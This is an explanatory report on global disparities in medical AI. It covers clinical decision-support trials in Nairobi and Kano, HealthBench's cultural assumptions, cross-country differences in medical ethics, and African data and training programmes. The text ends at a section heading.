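A tool for finding bleeding and blocked arteries in brain scans performed well across the United States. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* tested how well it detects bleeding on scans from 204 cities in 44 states, a much wider spread than Kaushal and colleagues found, though still within one country.

For some uses, nobody has run such a test in Africa. *AI for Poststroke Epilepsy*, from October 2026, looked for models that use brain images to predict which stroke patients will develop epilepsy. A first search found none built or tested with African data. It is therefore unclear whether these models would work well in African hospitals.

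### The AI assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and no medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o without the patient's name and returns comments on the diagnosis and treatment. Three studies of the tool have come to different conclusions, partly because they measure different things.

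*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) contains the earliest data. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when officers had to click a button to get advice. The physicians judged that 99% of the advice fitted local guidelines.

Two of the mistakes look like the kind that foreign data would cause. GPT-4o treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It also expanded "FGC" to "female genital circumcision", when the officer had meant "fair general condition".

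Such mistakes were rare, however. The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 responses (7.8%), and only three of these were flagged because the advice didn't suit the local culture or setting. Unsuitable drugs (54 responses) and overlooked diagnoses (37) were far more common. Some of those errors may also have come from unfamiliarity with Kenya, but a model can recommend the wrong drug anywhere. Officers followed this advice at least partly in 67 cases, but later checks found no patient who had been hurt by it.

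Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal. The instructions sent to GPT-4o with each case include a summary of clinical guidelines and details of how Penda works. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without this version over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the officers who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those officers' patients said they didn't feel better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the authors work for Penda or OpenAI, so an independent test was needed.

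#### The randomised trial

A team led from a Kenyan research institute ran that test as a trial with 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and published it as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The team randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have the tool and 51 to work without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a patient coming back with the same complaint or having to go to hospital. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

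After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the result reversed, and the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a range of uncertainty from 45% lower to 8% higher. This is probably because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. In Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while in Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw percentages are misleading. Both the raw and adjusted differences could be due to chance.

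The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. A benefit that large now looks unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller one. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which a clinical officer, Njeri, says the tool helped her spot a child's illness she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A few such cases among thousands of coughs and fevers would matter a great deal to the families but hardly change the average.

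Other results favoured the tool. A panel of Kenyan physicians more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes appropriate when the officer had used it. The tool cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

#### Better notes and better care

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, gives a reason for caution about the improved notes. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after comments from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient separately, provided the treatment, and later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Other physicians, at a university and a teaching hospital, rated some of the plans from the written notes alone.

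The physicians who saw only the notes preferred the revised plans, but those who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Comments from the model led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add needless tests for anaemia and urinary infections. The health workers did not detect significantly more illness.

The model made almost four recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. The workers were barely better than chance at picking the recommendations that brought their plan closer to the physician's. This weakens the common reassurance that a human will filter out medical AI's bad advice, though physicians with more training might do better.

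In Nairobi, as in Kano, the clearest gains were in the patient records. Korom and colleagues' error rates and the trial's ratings of diagnoses and treatment plans both come from reviewers who read those records. If a language model makes notes more complete and persuasive, reviewers may see fewer errors even when the patient gets much the same care.

None of these studies can show that foreign training data caused the disappointing results, because none ran the same tool in a rich country for comparison. Language models may help just as little in clinics there. A proper test would compare two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training data include local patients. Hasheminasab and colleagues came closest to this in Pakistan, but they measured how well models read notes, and no patient's care depended on the result.

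The Nairobi studies suggest that a general model can follow local practice fairly well if its instructions contain the local guidelines. A clinic may then need little or no local data for training, but it still needs local data for testing. People in Nairobi learned about the oxygen readings only because Kenyan physicians went through the records.

### What dataset makers should disclose

Including more kinds of patients in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will be equally accurate for them. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that used the past cost of patients' care to predict how much care they needed. Black patients had received too little care in the past, so their costs were lower and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Adding more Black patients to the data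 would have repeated the error because past cost was the wrong label, so the remedy was to redesign the algorithm.

Measuring devices can cause similar errors. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger, overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin, so a dataset that includes many of these patients would also include many readings that are too high.

Alderman and colleagues' paper sets out the 29 recommendations of STANDING Together, an international project on health data for AI. Of these, 18 are for people who make datasets and 11 are for people who use them. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the recommendations, and 194 of them, from 25 countries, voted online on the drafts.

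The makers should publish a plain-language description that covers, among other things:

- where and when the data originated, how the makers selected them, and what patients were told about their use
- which groups of people are in the dataset, which are missing, and why
- how much information is missing, and whether more is missing for some groups than for others
- who assigned the labels, and which labels are likely to be biased
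- known faults in the measuring devices, and any changes that the makers made to the data.

Developers who use a dataset should identify in advance which groups a model might serve badly, and report its accuracy for each. They should also look for unexpected differences between other groups, and say how the patients in the data differ from those who will use the product.

The recommendations set no quotas. They say that the data should represent the people a product is intended for, but they ask a developer who can't manage this to say so and explain why. They are voluntary unless a regulator or funder requires them. They would mainly supply information that auditors keep finding is missing. For example, 74% of eye datasets have no information about the patients' age, sex or ethnicity.

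Publishing patients' sexual orientation could lead to their imprisonment in some countries, so the recommendations allow makers to give such details only as totals. Relevant categories also differ between countries. Caste may matter for health in some countries but not others, and a single worldwide list of ethnic groups would fit few countries well.

Good documentation can show a hospital that a model was trained on data from patients unlike its own. The hospital still has to test the model on its own patients to find out how accurate it is, and this can take a lot of them. If the true sensitivity is 90%, a test on 100 people with the disease will estimate it to within about six percentage points either way. To find those 100, the hospital would have to examine about 1,000 people if 10% have the disease, or about 10,000 if 1% do.

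## Whose values enter medical AI

A model could be equally accurate everywhere and still suit one country better than another, because its makers have to decide what counts as a good result. That choice depends on medical knowledge, but also on how much people mind different harms and who they think should decide.

### Where the makers have to choose

| Choice | Medical example | What depends on it |
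| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome to predict | A model that ranks patients for a donor kidney can predict who will die soonest without one, or who will live longest with one. | The first ranking favours the sickest patients, the second tends to favour the young. |
| Label | American guidelines define high blood pressure as 130/80 or above, Japanese ones as 140/90 or above. | A lower limit may prevent some strokes but puts more people on pills they didn't need. |
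| Alarm threshold | An eye-screening model flags everyone above a certain risk. | A lower threshold misses fewer cases but sends more healthy people to a specialist. |
| Consent and disclosure | A hospital's chatbot has access to a leukaemia result that the patient hasn't heard yet. | It can tell the patient, wait for the doctor, or let the family hear first. |
| Marking scheme | A test of chatbots gives points for mentioning American law on breastfeeding in public. | This is useful to a mother in Ohio but not to one in Mumbai. |

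A clinic can change some of these choices after the model is finished. It can raise the alarm threshold in a minute, but changing the label requires retraining the model. The marking scheme can also affect future models, because developers who compare two versions tend to keep the one that scores higher.

Consent also covers the use of AI itself. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* argues that doctors should tell patients whether a language model is involved, what it does, and whether their information leaves the hospital. The paper expresses doubt that patients have an unlimited right to forbid the tools a doctor uses to think. Another society might reasonably set that limit elsewhere.

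### The same alarm in a city and a village

Suppose a model estimates each diabetic patient's risk of eye disease, and everyone above a cut-off has to see a specialist. Finding a case early is worth 40 days' wages to the patient. In a city, the visit takes two hours and so costs a quarter of a day's wages. For a patient in a remote village, it costs two days' wages, half of that for the long journey.

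A visit is worthwhile if risk × benefit is greater than the cost, so

best cut-off = cost ÷ benefit

City: 0.25 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.6%

Village: 2 ÷ 40 = 5%

The next table applies this to 1,000 people in each place, with the same mix of risks. The last two columns show the total gain or loss, in days' wages, from flagging each group.

| Risk | People | Cases | City | Village |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
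| 30% | 50 | 15 | +587.5 | +500 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | +375 | +200 |
| 2% | 250 | 5 | +137.5 | −300 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 3 | −30 | −1,080 |

The city should flag the first three groups, which gives 370 false alarms and finds 30 of the 33 cases. The village should flag only the first two, which gives 125 false alarms and finds 25 cases. With the city's cut-off, the village would find five more cases, but 245 more healthy people would make the journey for nothing.

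The model's estimates are correct in both places, so better training data would not remove the difference. But the figure of 40 days' wages is a value judgement. Someone who valued the benefit at 200 days' wages would set the village cut-off at 1% and flag the third group there too. The calculation also counts a lost day as the same loss for everyone. People who care most about the worst-off might accept 245 wasted journeys to save the sight of a few.

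If a visiting clinic cut the cost to a quarter of a day's wages, the city's cut-off would be right for the village too. Programmes that screen for tuberculosis with X-ray software already choose their own cut-off, so local people can choose it if the developer makes it adjustable.

### HealthBench

A marking scheme is harder to adjust locally. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a public test of how well language models answer health questions. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 marking criteria developed by 262 physicians from 60 countries. About 85% of the conversations are in English, and most are synthetic.

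Each criterion describes something that a good or bad answer would contain and carries between −10 and +10 points. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

points for the criteria met ÷ the most points an answer could earn

The points in HealthBench are value judgements, since someone has to decide whether a warning about side effects matters more than a clear explanation. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival test, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for these weights.

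HealthBench carries American assumptions even though physicians from 60 countries contributed to it. Dey, S and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, used it to test Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that a Mumbai nonprofit built for women in a poor community. They gave the chatbot 330 questions on sexual and reproductive health, and it answered 244. Its HealthBench scores were low, although local health workers had rated several of the answers highly.

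One woman asked how much it costs to have a contraceptive coil fitted. Myna Bolo said that government hospitals do it free and gave a pharmacy price in rupees, but the criterion required American insurance rules and a price in dollars. Another woman asked about a late period. Myna Bolo suggested a pregnancy test "if there's a chance", while the criterion required it to recommend a test explicitly if she was sexually active. Dey and colleagues defend the vaguer wording because sex before marriage is taboo for many of the chatbot's users.

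Some of the low marks may have been fair. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was crying every day and wanted medicine. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor. The criterion required examples of antidepressants. The researchers reply that a chatbot shouldn't suggest prescription drugs, but a doctor in Mumbai might also have wanted her to know that effective treatment exists. The nonprofit that built the chatbot took part in the study, which shows that American assumptions lowered some marks but doesn't count how many.

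#### HealthBench in Japan

Two Japanese studies tried to measure the problem. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to assess whether HealthBench would work in Japan. The model rated 82% of the conversations usable without changes, but only 39% of the sets of criteria.

The second figure sounds worse than it is. Each conversation has about ten criteria, and a single unsuitable one is enough to make the set need changes. If unsuitable criteria were scattered at random, 9% of them would be enough to affect about 60% of the sets:

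1 − 0.91^9.7 ≈ 60%

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, had physicians check a Japanese adaptation of 79 of the conversations. The changes included the emergency number, the helplines and the way insurance pays for screening. Changing names was not always enough, because products can differ in other ways. For example, one criterion concerned the ingredients of an Italian cough syrup. The Japanese syrup has different ingredients, so changing only the name would have made the criterion penalise a true statement.

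The team then graded 18 models with both the adapted criteria and a plain translation. Among the criteria whose text had changed, 17.7% of the verdicts flipped. Grading the same answers again flipped 7.3%, so the adaptation accounts for roughly ten percentage points. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a reported rank correlation of 0.817, which means that only about 14 of the 153 pairs of models switched order. A Japanese hospital can therefore use HealthBench to judge roughly which models are better, but not to judge reliably whether a particular answer suits a Japanese patient.

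#### Opinion and evidence

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a Kenyan critique of HealthBench by Mutisya and colleagues. They objected that HealthBench relies on expert opinion where stronger evidence exists, neglects tropical diseases and assumes Western clinical practice. They proposed a test based on clinical guidelines but did not run one.

*Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) examined HealthBench Professional, a later test based on clinicians' own chats, and found support in published guidelines for 881 of the 985 clinical criteria (89%). This partly answers the complaint about opinion, at least for the newer test, but not the complaint about region, because guidelines also differ between countries.

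The criteria also come from doctors, and patients may want something else. Dey and colleagues found that HealthBench often rewards long, guideline-style answers, but the women they work with prefer short ones that give the next step. This difference would remain even if every country had its own panel of doctors.

### Telling the patient or the family

Doctors in different countries disagree about how openly to tell patients a diagnosis. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) cites a study of how 109 physicians would communicate a diagnosis of leukaemia. Those in the United States were more likely to tell the patient directly, while those in Argentina, Brazil and India more often chose to give the news in stages or tell a relative first. Muaygil (2025) reports that doctors in Saudi Arabia are often torn between a duty to tell the patient the truth and families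 who want them to conceal it.

A simple contrast between an individualist West and a family-minded East doesn't fit all the evidence, though. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* points out that Western patients also usually decide with relatives and friends, so the difference may be more in theory than in practice. Views also vary within the East. In *Thoughts and Behaviors of Chinese and Japanese Doctors*, doctors from the two countries assessed a hypothetical death similarly but differed on how to talk to the bereaved family and whether to apologise for mistakes.

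Despite these differences, the core of medical ethics may be widely shared. Doctors in many countries learn the same four principles: respect the patient's wishes (autonomy), do good (beneficence), avoid harm (nonmaleficence) and be fair (justice). Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, found that doctors in every region preferred language models' answers to those other doctors had posted on Reddit. We would expect this if doctors shared a standard for good answers, but only 52 took part, and nearly half worked in North America.

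The four principles are not ranked, so they don't determine what a chatbot should do when they conflict, such as when a daughter asks it not to tell her father that he has cancer.

#### Disagreement within countries

For *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt to the culture that goes with the language. Of the medical professionals, 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States wanted the same answer in every language.

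The gap between Germany and the United States is statistically significant, but each country is also divided. The chance that two randomly chosen medical professionals disagree is

two Germans: 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 46%

two Americans: 2 × 0.43 × 0.57 ≈ 49%

a German and an American: 0.65 × 0.57 + 0.35 × 0.43 ≈ 52%

Respondents from different countries were only slightly more likely to disagree than those from the same country. Profession mattered more, as at least 75% of the anthropologists in each country wanted models to adapt. These results support the view that values differ about as much within countries as between them, but they cover only one question and three rich Western countries. Differences between countries might be larger in a survey that included India or Saudi Arabia.

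Bui and colleagues also asked 11 language models to answer as if they were these professionals. Models playing medical professionals chose the same answer everywhere 84% of the time, compared with 54% for real medical professionals. Developers therefore can't replace such surveys by asking a model what doctors in another country think.

### How language models answer ethical questions

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 language models and 25 American physicians the same 50 dilemmas. Each had two defensible options, such as keeping a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will or letting them go home. The researchers recorded whether each option promotes a principle (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0). Subtracting one option's values from the other's gives a difference *d* for each principle. They then found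 the weights *w* that best predict the choices:

log-odds of choosing the first option = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + *w*₃*d*₃ + *w*₄*d*₄

Finally, they converted the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Together they gave autonomy 43.7% of the weight. Eight of the models were no further from the physicians' combined profile than most individual physicians were. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy only 6% to 13% of the weight.

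Three of those four are American and one is Chinese. If American companies simply passed on the values of American doctors, their models should not be among those that give autonomy the least weight. But the exact weights are uncertain. When other physicians reassessed the options, the order of the four principles changed for 10 of the 12 models, although GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the physicians.

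The models were also much more consistent than the doctors as a group. In 82% of the cases, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can see another, but millions of people who consult the same model will get much the same advice. This uniformity would be a problem even if every country built its own model.

The doctors in this comparison were all American, most of them from academic hospitals. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) compared models with a panel at a single American institution, the Mayo Clinic. Neither study can show whether the models are closer to American doctors than to Indian or Brazilian ones.

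#### Comparisons with other cultures

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) simulated users from six cultures, including Afghan, Nepali and Vietnamese. Each user's earlier chats hinted at whether they followed customs such as deferring to elders, and the user then asked a health question. GPT-5.2 adapted its advice to 6.5% of the customs that users followed and 51.7% of those they rejected.

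The second figure was already 47.3% when the model knew nothing about the user, so most of its apparent success came from standard advice that happens to suit people who reject the custom. Leaving a custom out is also easier than working it into the advice. GPT-5.2 also did the grading and agreed with human graders only 62% to 64% of the time, so the percentages are rough.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared three American models' advice on personal dilemmas with public opinion in ten countries. On a scale from 1 (most collectivist) to 5 (most individualist), the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but it was also 0.68 for Germany, so "Western values" describes the advice poorly. In Japan, the advice was less individualist than public opinion.

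The study is weak evidence about medicine because only one of its ten dilemmas was about questioning a doctor, and the opinion data for that dilemma came from a general question about authority. A better study would give the same disclosure cases to models and to doctors and patients in each country.

### Whether the makers' country matters

According to one argument, concentration exports one society's norms because a few countries build most of the leading models, and people there write the rules for the models' behaviour, rate their answers and choose the tests. The models would then pick up those people's values, and patients elsewhere would receive advice based on them. The American assumptions in HealthBench are good evidence that a test can carry local norms abroad.

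**The claim that the makers' country shapes a model's values rests on argument rather than measurement.** None of these studies compares models that differ only in where their makers come from, and comparisons between existing models give the claim little support.

In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 yes-or-no ethics cases. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 approved the proposed action 44% of the time, compared with 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 39% for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These differences could be due to chance. Only Llama-3-8B, a small American model, stood out, at 17%. Similar totals can hide disagreement on individual cases, and 60 cases are too few to rule out modest differences between countries.

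Wherever a model is built, it also learns from the medical literature, most of which is in English. A country could therefore build its own model and still get one that reflects foreign medical practice. The number of medical AI papers a country publishes is an even weaker indicator of the values in a chatbot, since most of those papers are not about building one. Researchers could measure the makers' effect by training two copies of a model on the same text, then having people in a different country write the rules and rate the answers for each copy.

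### What regulators and clinicians can filter

Foreign values in a model matter less if someone local can reject or change them. A regulator can refuse to approve a product, a hospital can set its own threshold, and a doctor can ignore the advice.

The World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), its guidance on large models that handle text, images and other data, relies heavily on governments. It calls on them to use laws and regulation to hold medical models to ethical and human-rights standards, whatever the technology's risks or benefits. It also recommends that they provide or fund public computing power and datasets. Developers would have to follow ethical principles in return for access, according to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*.

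The WHO also warns against letting rich countries and the largest technology companies shape these models alone. *WHO: AI use in low-income countries could be 'dangerous'*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives a plausible but hypothetical example from the WHO's guidance. A health ministry in a poor country might ask a model to summarise how to treat a disease and get an approach that makes sense only in a rich country.

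Filters work best when patients use a model through an institution. Myna Bolo draws on its own store of local information and refers users to a doctor instead of naming drugs, and the Nairobi clinics put Kenyan guidelines into their tool's instructions. But many people ask general chatbots about their health with no such institution involved. Clinicians may not filter well either, since health workers in the Nigerian study were barely better than chance at identifying the model's useful suggestions.

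Local facts also seem easier to give a model than local priorities. When Varadarajan and colleagues told GPT-5.2 which customs each user followed, it still adapted to only 22% of them. A hospital that wants a doctor to speak to the patient before a chatbot reveals a diagnosis would do better to withhold the result from the chatbot until the doctor has done so than to tell the chatbot to wait.

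## Ways of bringing in more countries and what they have achieved

A country with little medical AI research can train more researchers, build its own datasets, join foreign projects or get access to computing power. Programmes of all these kinds exist, and some of the best documented are in Africa, where the gap is widest. Most report the people trained, grants awarded or datasets published, but few have checked what changed as a result.

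### Training and research communities

The Deep Learning Indaba is a yearly gathering of African AI students and researchers that began in Johannesburg in 2017. (*Indaba* is an isiZulu word for an important community meeting.) Volunteers run it, offering lessons, mentoring and research presentations. According to its *Impact Report 2025* (2026), 988 people came to the 2025 meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, and the organisers awarded 390 travel grants. They also supported 44 smaller national events with an average of about $2,000 each. Vukosi Marivate, one of the founders, writes in *The Deep Learning Indaba is, and always will be, its people* (2026) that the local network now reaches 47 of Africa's 55 countries.

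The Indaba produces few papers itself. Researchers submitted about 95 in 2025, and 19 appeared in its first full published proceedings. The AI Index's figures imply at least 2,000 credits for sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, so 19 papers hardly affect the region's share. Any effect the Indaba has on that share will come through the careers of the people who attend.

There is little evidence of how the event affects careers. Attendees who answered a survey gave it 4.5 out of 5 for helping shape their ideas about study and work, and many said it had led to a thesis supervisor, a collaboration or a paper. But satisfied attendees may have been more likely to answer, and people ambitious enough to apply might have done well anyway. The organisers acknowledge they have not measured long-term outcomes systematically, but are starting to survey former participants for up to a year.

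In 2025, 2,974 people applied and about a third of that number attended. A much better test would be to follow the applicants who only just got in and those who only just missed out, for about five years. Comparing the two groups would show fairly well how attendance affects a career. It would also show whether attendance makes people more likely to emigrate, which the impact report doesn't cover.

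Emigration could undo much of the benefit for African institutions. *Towards a Better Understanding of the Computer Vision Research Community in Africa* (2023) found that African institutions contributed 0.02% of the papers at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, over ten years. Including researchers who had moved abroad after working at an African institution raised the share to 0.2%, so about nine-tenths of these papers came from people who had left. This ratio is rough because the numbers of papers are tiny and the method misses anyone who left before taking a research post.

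More recent sources describe the problem but don't measure it. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) says that African specialists often leave for better facilities, funding and pay in Europe or North America. *The Africa AI Language Model Project*, from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, also lists the Gulf as a destination. Emigrants may still co-write papers with former colleagues at home, as scientists who move between China and the United States often do.

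#### Masakhane

Masakhane, which grew out of workshops at the Indaba, is a community of researchers who work on African languages. Its work matters for medicine because language models give their worst medical answers in languages with little text online. A paper in the Indaba's proceedings found that current models support only 42 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages.

Belay, Hussen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AfricaNLP*, identified 1,902 papers on African language technology from 2005 to 2025. Output rose sharply after 2019. Belay and colleagues credit communities such as Masakhane and models that can learn a new language from relatively little text, both of which appeared at about that time. *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* (2025), a survey of 884 papers from five years, lists funding programmes as another cause, but neither survey can separate these effects.

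The institutions with the most papers are mostly outside Africa, although the University of Pretoria and Stellenbosch University also rank high. More research on African languages therefore does not necessarily mean more research in Africa.

Masakhane recently began awarding grants. Its African Languages Hub chose 26 projects from more than 800 applications to the LINGUA Africa programme, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). The largest grants are $250,000, so the total can't be much more than $6.5 million. Some winners receive only computing time, according to the Masakhane African Languages Hub. The Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google.org provide the money and computing. The Gates Foundation separately committed just under $5 million over 40 months to Masakhane's work on language models and tools, according to its *Masakhane Research Foundation*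 (2025). An African organisation now chooses the projects, but it would have little to distribute if a few foreign donors withdrew.

### Locally built data

The Lacuna Fund pays researchers in low- and middle-income countries to create missing datasets. Its founders include the Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org and Canada's International Development Research Centre. A steering committee sets the direction, and panels of specialists write the calls for proposals and choose the winners (Lacuna Fund, 2023). In an early review, the Lacuna Fund (2021) reported that panel members from the region helped because they knew what was needed there.

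The fund has supported work on some subjects that medical AI research neglects. Lacuna Fund's *2023 Sexual, Reproductive and Maternal Health and Rights Awardees* lists projects on cervical cancer, high-risk pregnancies and the care of mothers and babies after they leave hospital. Very little medical AI research covers pregnancy and childbirth, so even a few good datasets could make a difference.

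By mid-2025 the Lacuna Fund had helped create more than 75 datasets, 44 of which were available through its website. It then began to hand over its management to four partners in Africa and Latin America, including Masakhane and the University of Pretoria, according to its website. Few other programmes have handed over control as well as providing money.

It is less clear what the datasets have achieved, because counting them doesn't show whether anyone has used them to train a useful model. Outsiders can also benefit most from an open dataset. If a Kenyan team publishes its cervical images, a foreign company with thousands of chips may build a product from them before the team can. Restricting access would protect the team but also keep out other African researchers.

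#### AfriMed-QA

*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) is a test of medical knowledge built mainly by African contributors. It contains 15,275 questions written by 621 people from 16 countries. About 10,000 are questions a patient might ask, and 3,910 are expert multiple-choice questions. Contributors earned between $5 and $100 an hour, and none could supply more than 300 questions. The team told clinicians who contributed to draw only on African sources and not to copy from American exam guides.

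The team then tested 30 language models. GPT-4o did best on the expert multiple-choice questions, with 79% correct. Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) scored between 40% and 60%. The smallest, Gemma-2B, scored 17%. Guessing would give at least 20% on questions with one right answer and at most five options, so Gemma-2B probably often failed to give an answer in a usable form.

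GPT-4o scored almost nine percentage points lower on the African questions than on MedQA, a test based on the American medical licensing exam. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that the gap may be due to the models' training data, which is mainly Western. That is plausible, but the African questions may also be harder, or the models may have seen MedQA's questions in training, since it has been online since 2020. The models did better on questions that mention an African place than on those that don't, but trainees wrote most of the questions that mention one, so those may have been easier for other reasons.

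Newer models do better. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for ten models on the multiple-choice part, ranging from 67% to 86%, and half of them are above GPT-4o's 79%. If scores keep rising, the test will soon be of little use for comparing the best models, but it can still show which small models are unsafe.

More than 60% of the expert multiple-choice questions come from West Africa, and all the questions are in English. The test therefore can't show how well a model would answer a Swahili-speaking patient in Tanzania.

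Control over AfriMed-QA is shared unevenly. Intron Health, a company that had built a website to record African clinicians' speech, provided the platform. Its partners also include Masakhane, Google Research and the Georgia Institute of Technology. The questions are free for non-commercial use if users credit the source and share any adapted version on the same terms. A start-up in Lagos that wants to sell a product trained on them therefore needs permission, just as a large American company does. Being paid to write the questions doesn't give contributors a say in who uses them. The last-named author works at Google Research, so counting papers by their lead author's country would probably credit this largely African project to the United States.

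### Training a model without moving patient records

Privacy laws often make it hard to send patient records abroad, and hospitals may not want to give them away. Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model while each keeps its own records.

1. A central server sends every hospital a copy of the current model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients for a short time, which changes the model's parameters.
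3. The hospitals send the changed parameters back, but no records.
4. The server averages the parameters and sends out the new model for the next round.

In the standard method, hospitals with more patients count for more. If hospital *k* has *n*ₖ of the *n* patients and returns the value *w*ₖ for some parameter, then

new value = Σ (*n*ₖ ÷ *n*) × *w*ₖ

Suppose the parameter starts at 0.40.

| Hospital | Patients | Value returned | Change | Effect on the average |
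| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5,000 | 0.44 | +0.04 | +0.020 |
| B | 4,000 | 0.46 | +0.06 | +0.024 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.60 | +0.20 | +0.020 |

The new value is 0.464. Hospital C's patients seem to be very different from the others, since its own training moved the parameter by 0.20. The shared model moves only a third of the way towards C's value. A small hospital can take part in every round and still get a model that mostly suits the large ones. Training the final model further on C's own patients may help.

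One of the largest medical trials of federated learning concerned glioblastoma, a rare and aggressive brain tumour. Pati and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, trained a model to outline tumours on scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. It was 33% better than a model trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons try to remove, and 23% better at outlining the whole tumour. But the public data came from only 231 patients, so the comparison can't separate the effect of including more countries from the effect of having 27 times as many patients.

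To join this project, a hospital needed an MRI scanner, digital scans, specialists to outline tumours, a computer that could train the model and someone to maintain the software. Olatunji and colleagues note that many African hospitals have historically kept their records on paper. Federated learning leaves these hospitals out because the model can't train on paper records. It mainly benefits hospitals that have good digital records but can't share them.

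A reliable internet connection matters too. A model with 30 million parameters is about 120 megabytes at the usual precision. Sending it both ways in each of 100 training rounds uses 24 gigabytes, which is easy for a university hospital to handle but expensive for a clinic on mobile data.

Keeping records on site doesn't give a hospital control over the project, because the organisers usually decide which disease to study and who may use the finished model. An attacker can also sometimes reconstruct parts of the training data from the parameters a hospital sends. Encryption and added noise reduce this risk, though noise can make the model less accurate.

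### Joint projects with richer countries

A foreign partner may bring citations, money and equipment, but it often ends up with most of the control, even if nobody intends it. A funder may require the main applicant to be at an institution that has managed large grants, and such institutions tend to be in rich countries. That institution then holds the budget and hires the data scientists. The records go to its servers because the computing power is there, so its staff do the analysis and write the paper. The local doctors may have spent years collecting data for a research question they didn't choose.

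Authorship shows part of this imbalance. *Stuck in the middle* (Hedt-Gauthier et al., 2019) examined 7,100 papers on health research in Africa. The first author was from the country under study in 53% of the papers, but in only 23% of those with co-authors from leading American universities. Nobody seems to have repeated the study for medical AI.

Funding can also stop for reasons unrelated to the local partner. The Fogarty International Center's *Progress Report* (2026) describes DS-I Africa, a health data science programme funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with research hubs in Africa. In May 2025 the NIH stopped issuing grants that pass money from an American institution to a foreign one until it had a new system for tracking them.

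#### Ethics dumping

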